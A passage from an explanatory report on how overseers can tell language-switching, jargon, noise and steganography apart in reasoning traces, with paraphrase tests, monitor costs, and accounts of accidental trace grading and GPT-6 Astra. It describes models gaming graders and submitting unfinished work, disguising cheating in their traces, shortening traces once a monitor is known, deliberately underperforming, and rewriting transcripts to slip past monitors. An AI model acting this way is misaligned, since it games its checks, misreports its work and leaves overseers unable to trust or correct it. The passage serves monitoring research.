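Two kinds of evidence support the tested entry. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally when added as filler after a question. Liu and colleagues found that their internalised model depended much less on what its trace was about than the healthy model did. In both cases, researchers had introduced the meaningless text by prompting or training. Nobody has shown in the same way that the stray words in o3's traces are interchangeable.

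Liu and colleagues tested rewording on visible code words. Their results give some support to the expectation for jargon but very little to the one for steganography. Schulz and colleagues came closer to testing the last row. They corrupted a hidden value, and most of the successful models failed to recover, but changing a value isn't the same as rewording the text around it.

Once the overseer has ruled out a serving fault, the tests work best in roughly the order of the columns. Translation is quick, and if the translated text makes sense and fits the rest of the trace, the overseer may not need to go on. A glossary takes much longer to make, so it is worth replacing the strange text with filler first. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the content of that text, so there is no need for a glossary.

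Suppose an overseer sees the word "lantern" in a trace, and the model gives its answer with probability 0.90. Translation changes nothing because the word is already English. Replacing every "lantern" with an unrelated word lowers the probability to 0.30, so the word probably isn't noise. Replacing "lantern" with "result so far" instead gives a probability of 0.87, which matches the table's prediction for jargon. If the first replacement had only lowered the probability to 0.89, the overseer could have stopped testing and treated "lantern" as noise.

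These tests work only if the model's answer depends on the content of its trace. A model can solve the original egg problem without a trace, so none of the replacements would change the answer, and jargon would look like noise. An overseer should therefore measure necessity first, and choose harder questions of the same type if it is close to zero.

### When jargon looks like steganography

Rewording is the only test in the table that could expose steganographic reasoning, but it can give a false alarm. The paraphrasing model relies on the usual meanings of words, so if a trace uses a word in a private sense, the paraphrasing model may replace it with a synonym for the wrong meaning. The model that wrote the trace can then no longer use it, just as if the rewording had destroyed a hidden message.

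The earlier example about fixing a program includes the sentence "Scoreboard probably reads only the last line, so get the last line right." If the model uses "scoreboard" to mean the program that grades its work, this sentence gives it a reason to concentrate on the last line. A paraphraser might write "The display likely shows just the final line, so make sure that line is correct." That's a fair rewording of the English, but it no longer refers to the grader, so the model may go on to do something different.

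The mistake is more likely because both versions look ordinary. A tester sees a readable trace that stops working when someone rewords it, which is the expected sign of steganography. If "lantern" appeared in a sum, the tester would at least have a strange word to investigate, but o3's "watchers" and "scoreboard" were much harder to notice.

Three versions of the rewording can separate the two explanations. The figures here are invented, and the original probability is again 0.90.

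| Change to the trace | If "scoreboard" is jargon for a grader | If the text hides a message |
|---|---|---|
| Reword everything | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reword everything except "scoreboard" | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Reword everything, with "grader" for "scoreboard" | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The first row gives a paraphrasability of −0.93 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them alone, but the other two rows can. If protecting one word preserves the answer, the model was relying on that word. If replacing the word with its glossary meaning also preserves the answer, the model was relying on the word's meaning. If the answer is lost in all three rows, steganography becomes more likely, though the tester may have missed a second drifted word.

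If the answer survives when "scoreboard" stays but not when "grader" replaces it, the result is as ambiguous as any other failed substitution.

Paraphrasers can also make the opposite mistake: they may leave a strange word alone because they have no synonym for it. Rewording would then have little effect on a trace full of private vocabulary, and the trace would pass as ordinary prose. This could be one reason rewording had such a tiny effect on Liu and colleagues' encoded model, since a paraphraser has no obvious reason to change "shark" in a sentence about a grid. Checking which strange words survived the rewording would show whether this happened.

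Paraphrasing can also mislead when a trace mixes two languages. If the paraphraser turns a Chinese clause into English and the model works better in Chinese, the answer may become less likely even though nothing was hidden. The simplest precaution is to tell the paraphraser to keep each sentence in its original language.

### Why deleting text misleads

The most obvious test of whether a model needs some text is to delete it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* did this with QwQ, cutting each trace where its illegibility score reached 6 and making the model answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%, which the paper took as a sign that the illegible text was useful.

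But the cut also removed every legible step after that point. Consider the noisy version of the egg sum:

> 17 × 6 = 102 velvet velvet onward velvet 102 − 5 velvet = 97.

Cutting the trace at the first "velvet" leaves "17 × 6 = 102" and removes the subtraction. On a harder problem, the model would probably then get the answer wrong, but that wouldn't show whether "velvet" mattered, because the missing arithmetic could explain the error. To test the word itself, a researcher has to remove "velvet" and "onward" and leave the arithmetic in place.

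Even that careful edit can lower accuracy just because the cleaned trace is unfamiliar to the model, as deleting empty text did for Baherwani and colleagues. In an exploratory test from Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking the model to break its reasoning into blocks, without rewording it, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. If the researchers had also reworded the blocks and measured only the total loss, they might have attributed that loss to hidden reasoning.

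Replacing an important passage with unfamiliar text can also make the passage look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model may blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. It replaced sentences in the model's traces with handwritten ones, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in other contexts. These edits had little effect on what the model did. They often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly wrote over them.

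When the researchers instead had the model write its own new sentence at that point, the effects were much larger. For some types of sentence, this removed blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. In the same scenarios, sentences about self-preservation had little effect under any method, so resampling doesn't make every sentence look important.

The same technique could help with strange words. A researcher can stop the trace just before "velvet", let the model continue many times, and keep the continuations that leave the word out. The model still writes all the text itself. If these continuations reach the right answer as often as the ones with "velvet", the word is probably noise. The method fails when the model almost always writes the word, because too few continuations will leave it out, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

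Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have this weakness. Removing or replacing a trace may disrupt some model families more than others because of differences in training. A model that has never answered without a trace could get a high necessity score partly because the situation is new to it. Comparing each model with its own earlier version reduces the problem, but only if training hasn't also changed how well the model handles edited text.

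### Retraining on reworded traces

Another way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar text is to train a model on the edited traces until it is used to them. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* to test whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding reasoning in how its traces were worded and formatted, such as in its choice of phrasing or list format.

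Roger took 10,000 traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had led to correct answers in mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them using rules that standardised their style. Roger then trained two copies of the base model (the version before any training in reasoning), one on the original traces and one on the reworded ones. If the original wording had carried hidden steps that the model needed, the second copy should have done worse.

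The two copies performed almost equally well on MATH, a set of competition problems. Two other copies, one trained to answer after an empty trace and the other after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. So the model needed written reasoning, not just room to compute, but it didn't need the exact wording. For this checkpoint and this kind of problem, that is good evidence against encoded or steganographic reasoning.

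Variations on the experiment mostly gave the same result. Weaker base models did much worse overall, but they did about as well with reworded traces as with the originals. Paraphrasing each trace in pieces gave somewhat worse results, especially for small models. Anthropic notes that these traces were less consistent in style, and a less consistent style is harder to learn whether or not the original hid anything.

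The published examples show that the rewording changed more than style. In one problem, the original model found the correct value, −2, and then double-checked it. In the reworded trace, a claim that the value is wrong comes before the check. The copy trained on reworded traces also learned to label correct steps as wrong. Its accuracy was still close to the other copy's, so similar accuracy can't show that the rewording preserved every part of the meaning.

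Roger also trained models on traces with words deleted at random. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more, with no significant difference between original and reworded traces. Damaged text can therefore lower accuracy even after retraining, which matters when using the method to test noise.

The January researchers proposed comparing a copy of the model trained on full traces with one trained on cleaned-up traces. To test "velvet" this way, a researcher could add a third copy, trained on traces with the same number of ordinary words deleted. If the cleaned-up copy matches the full copy and the third does worse, the strange words were noise. To test for jargon, the researcher would replace the strange words with their glossary meanings instead of deleting them. In both tests, the copies should start from a version of the model that hasn't yet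 learned the strange words, or they may put them back.

Unlike the other tests, retraining shows whether a model can learn to reach the answers from plain text, not whether the original model was using something hidden. Anthropic points out that hidden reasoning might help a model while it is learning but not be needed when another copy learns from the finished traces. The two copies would then do equally well even though the original had been hiding something.

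A reply to *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that rewording the trace while the original model writes it would be better evidence. Another model would rewrite each passage before the original model went on, so the original would never continue from its own wording. This would test the model the overseer cares about. But the 7% loss makes this kind of test hard to interpret, since the model would have to work from unfamiliar text throughout.

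A model can pass either version of the test and still be hiding something, because rewording doesn't remove every hidden channel. A failure also needs checking. If the copy trained on reworded traces had done much worse, the cause might have been an awkward style, or a word whose meaning had drifted and that the paraphraser got wrong. Roger would have needed to repeat the experiment with those words left unchanged before blaming a hidden message.

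## Which monitor does each kind need, and what does a wrong label cost?

An overseer needs a translator for language switching and a reader with a glossary for drifted jargon. For noise, the overseer needs to check how the host runs the model and what the model can do without a reasoning trace. Steganography is the hardest to monitor, because the overseer needs both paraphrase tests and evidence from outside the text. The cost column in this table compares the amount of work.

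| Kind | Monitor | What it needs | Cost | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Translator, with a word-for-word gloss | The original text | Low, since a program can translate every trace | Private meanings and hidden messages |
| Drifted jargon | Reader with a glossary for that version of the model | Many traces, and the model itself to test meanings on | High, and it recurs with each retraining | Changed words that nobody has noticed |
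| Noise tokens | Check on the deployment and on no-trace ability | A trusted deployment, and tasks with known answers | Moderate, mostly repeated runs | What the model computes while it writes the noise |
| Steganographic reasoning | Paraphrase tests plus outside evidence | Runs on altered traces, a record of the model's actions and, if possible, its activations | Highest | Hidden content that survives rewording and hasn't yet affected an action |

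The first two monitors and the paraphrase tests need the reasoning trace, which outsiders often don't have. OpenAI, for example, gives users summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), up to 80% of these summaries were missing when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

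### Which check comes first?

Take a made-up case. A company asks a model to repair a program that prints wrong totals in a sales report. The model's trace ends like this:

> Last line fixed. 其他行的总数还是错的。 Scoreboard reads only the last line, so done. Velvet onward velvet velvet.

The overseer should already have verified the deployment. That takes hours, but one result covers every trace from the same deployment, so it adds very little time per trace. If the host passed that check and the odd words return when the overseer reruns the prompt, they probably come from the model's weights.

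The next step is to translate the Chinese sentence, which means "The totals in the other lines are still wrong." That makes the trace more puzzling, because the model then writes that it's done.

Before starting a glossary, the reader should check the files and instructions the model was working from. AISI found more phrases with unclear meanings in GPT-6 Astra's traces than in those of earlier OpenAI models, but expected some of them to make sense in context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules. If the sales program had a component called Scoreboard, the reader could look it up, but suppose it has none.

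The overseer now has to run the model again, 100 times for each change to the trace. These results are invented:

| Change to the trace | Runs in which the model submits the unfinished program |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Remove the whole trace | 22 |
| Replace the "velvet" sentence with other stray words | 79 |
| Replace "scoreboard" with an unrelated word | 31 |
| Replace "scoreboard" with "grader" | 78 |
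| Reword everything except "scoreboard" | 77 |

The model's behaviour depends on the trace, so the other tests are informative. The "velvet" sentence is noise, and the overseer can ignore it. "Scoreboard" matters, so it is worth having a person collect other uses of the word and propose a meaning, and "grader" fits. The last row shows no sign of a hidden message that affects this decision.

Finally, the overseer checks the submitted program and confirms that it prints wrong totals on every line but the last. The model had written that the work was unfinished and that it was stopping because the grader wouldn't notice. The overseer needed both the translation and the glossary to understand this.

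### Why most alarms are false

The order also affects how many alarms are real. The following figures are invented too. Suppose an overseer has 100,000 traces and 10 of them hide reasoning. A paraphrase test catches 95% of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,990:

real flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.02 × 99,990 ≈ 2,000

Only about one flag in 200 is correct, even though the test rarely mislabels a trace. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the overseer spends about 1,000 hours finding nine or ten correctly flagged traces.

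Suppose that 6,000 of the traces contain foreign words or drifted jargon. Paraphrasers often garble these, so they account for 1,800 of the false alarms. If the overseer first translates and glosses these traces and removes them from the set, 200 false alarms remain. About one flag in 22 is then real, and investigating the flags takes about 105 hours.

This works because those traces cause most of the false alarms. If every innocent trace were equally likely to set off the test, removing 6,000 of them would prevent only 120 false alarms, and still only about one flag in 200 would be real.

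Taking traces out can also remove some that contain hidden reasoning. If 2 of the 10 traces with hidden reasoning also contain a Chinese sentence, they never get the paraphrase test. It is safer to keep the translated and glossed traces and run the test on them too, telling the paraphraser to leave the foreign and glossed words unchanged.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it keeps 9 of the 9.5 real flags and only 4 of the 200 false ones, so about two thirds of the remaining flags are real. A second paraphraser is unlikely to do this well, because it would probably mishandle the same private words as the first. The model's actions or activations are more likely to give independent evidence, so the table pairs paraphrase tests with evidence from outside the text.

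Real monitoring involves similarly rare events. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its internal coding tasks with Astra, and a monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for seriously misaligned behaviour. A test with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag more than 1,000 of the same tasks. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Apart from synthetic tests of the monitor, every flag at that level so far has been a false alarm.

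### What each mistake costs

Treating jargon as noise discards evidence. In the sales-report trace, an overseer who dismisses the "scoreboard" sentence as nonsense sees only an unfinished program and a note that the totals are wrong, which looks like carelessness. The developer might respond by telling the model to be thorough, when the fault is a reward that checks only the last line. The overseer can correct the mistake later if someone has kept the original trace, but may have no reason to look at it again.

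Treating noise as a code wastes investigators' time, because a patient investigator could find a hidden meaning even in "Velvet onward velvet velvet". Investigators can guard against this by checking, as Tailor and colleagues did, that their decoding method finds nothing in unrelated text. This mistake is easier to limit than the others, because the overseer can decide in advance how many hours to spend.

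When it isn't clear whether a word is jargon or noise, the overseer should keep it until a replacement test shows which it is, because losing the one sentence that explains what the model did is worse than having to do a few hundred extra runs.

Treating a readable trace as safe is potentially the most harmful mistake, because nobody investigates it and the overseer may not learn of a hidden plan until the model acts on it.

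Readable traces can also mislead without hiding a message. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Sol tended to write openly that its workaround bypassed a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. But the monitor missed more of the cheating in Astra's shorter traces, partly because of this wording, and neither a translator nor a glossary would have helped.

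### Why not train the strangeness away?

If strange traces take so much work to monitor, a developer might prefer to penalise them during training. But the penalty could remove the sign of a problem without fixing it. For example, when Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for its bad reasoning, it kept cheating while its traces looked benign.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* notes that this result doesn't show whether the model had hidden its reasoning in the text or no longer needed to write it. The paper tested the first possibility by penalising words that a small model needed for its working. The model replaced them with other words or symbols and kept solving the problems the same way. It was using these substitutes to reach its answers, because when the researchers inserted a fixed substitute into the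 working on one task, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The habit also spread beyond the penalised words. In a task about story characters, the penalty applied only to certain names, but the model began to replace names it had never seen during training. A developer who penalises one harmless-looking set of words could therefore teach a model to avoid other words too.

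These toy experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a monitor that only searched for a list of forbidden strings. A human reader or a language model would have been harder to fool. On one task, only one of three long training runs succeeded. The researchers also penalised very short traces, to stop the model from escaping the penalty by writing nothing. A developer without that rule might end up with empty traces instead of coded ones.

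Still, the experiments show that a penalty can turn one kind of trace into another that is harder to monitor. The penalized words were plain English, but a reader would need a glossary to understand the words that replaced them. A penalty based on a legibility score could be worse because it would favor readable text that hides the real reasoning, although current models would more likely leave the reasoning out. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward carries less of this risk because it depends on which language the words belong to, not on what the trace reveals.

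Even a good monitor becomes less reliable when a model gets repeated feedback from it. For its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every kind of cheating as a severe issue. After up to ten rounds in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, but a developer that did would be giving its model much the same kind of feedback.

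Leaving the trace alone may not be enough either. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes an experiment that penalises the word "detector" only in a model's final output, then checks whether the word also becomes rarer in the trace, an effect called spillover. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that researchers have observed spillover and that it is a plausible cause of unreliable traces in released models.

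### When graders saw the traces by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally exposed traces to the training process. Anthropic reported that a technical error gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

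Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning. In its paraphrase test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning. This is good evidence that the wording didn't carry a hidden code, at least in mathematics. The test provides little evidence about omission, because a paraphrase can't restore a thought that the model never wrote down.

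Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have been clear about whether it even wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought.

Redwood Research argues that the largest error would have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, someone who inspects 100 random inputs to the reward code has about one chance in 4,000 of seeing no exposed trace (0.92^100). The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For errors that rare, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates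 that setting up a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had built a system to detect this kind of exposure, scanned its past training runs and found that graders had received the traces of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done much harm. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed the analysis before publication, OpenAI's main reasons were that seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the scores the graders gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

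The reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those cases, they would make up 1.5 in every 100,000 training attempts (1.5% × 0.1%). Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its trace, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

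Even with the corrected figure, the amount of training could be large. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, of which about 150 million would belong to these cases. OpenAI's comparison of graders can't rule out such a small effect. It showed that graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace could go unnoticed.

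OpenAI also trained models with deliberate exposure, usually with more affected samples than any of its released models had, and the properties it measured in the traces didn't change much. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but rare mentions of misaligned goals might be affected differently. The reviewer puts the chance that the error suppressed such mentions at about 3%. The favourable assessment also depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which didn't publish evidence for all its claims.

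Outsiders have little chance of spotting these accidents. Redwood Research, for example, had praised OpenAI in its earlier post about Anthropic for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. Preventing accidents also won't be enough if traces become less revealing for other reasons. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer, so training on answers changes both. Later models can also inherit the habit of writing down less when developers train them on text from earlier models.

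### What OpenAI says about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI hasn't seen evidence of steganographic reasoning, so it thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI released Astra because the model broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall, but says developers need ways to audit models without relying on their traces.

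OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, including more that are empty or nearly so. Most of the decline is therefore unrelated to strange text. None of the four kinds describes a missing trace, and the only monitor in the table that applies directly is the check on no-trace ability. AISI estimated that, without a trace, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

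Evidence from outside the trace makes up for some of this. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack until OpenAI mentioned in the prompt that such a monitor existed. Astra then wrote much shorter traces, and none at all for some attacks. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

Actions are less informative when the misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake, because a wrong answer by itself doesn't show whether the model knew the right one. When OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate errors, even with the full record.

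OpenAI's evidence on steganography comes largely from a test in which Astra had to secretly solve mathematics problems while it worked on software. Astra can solve these problems only by writing out between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It could solve some in secret, but a monitor with the full record always detected it. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't reason steganographically. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls this claim unjustified, and the claim does go further than the test. The monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which an overseer wouldn't know to do in practice, and OpenAI only instructed Astra to hide its work. Schulz and colleagues found that several models learned to hide their work after training on examples, even when instructions alone had failed. The wording in the safety overview, that OpenAI hasn't seen evidence of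 steganographic reasoning, is easier to defend.

The cause of Astra's greater control over its trace is also unclear. OpenAI had earlier reported that reinforcement learning reduced this control, by more than a factor of ten in one version of OLMo-3, but in Astra it increased during training of this kind. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders reading the trace didn't cause the increase, and is investigating whether it can reverse the change in future models.

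OpenAI expects that its current monitors will soon become much less reliable for many kinds of misbehaviour if later models decline in the same way. It is looking at alternatives such as monitoring activations and having models confess to misconduct. It says it won't accept a decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

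Any such limit would apply only to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry about Astra's looped design, in which text passes through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. They worry less about its effect on Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
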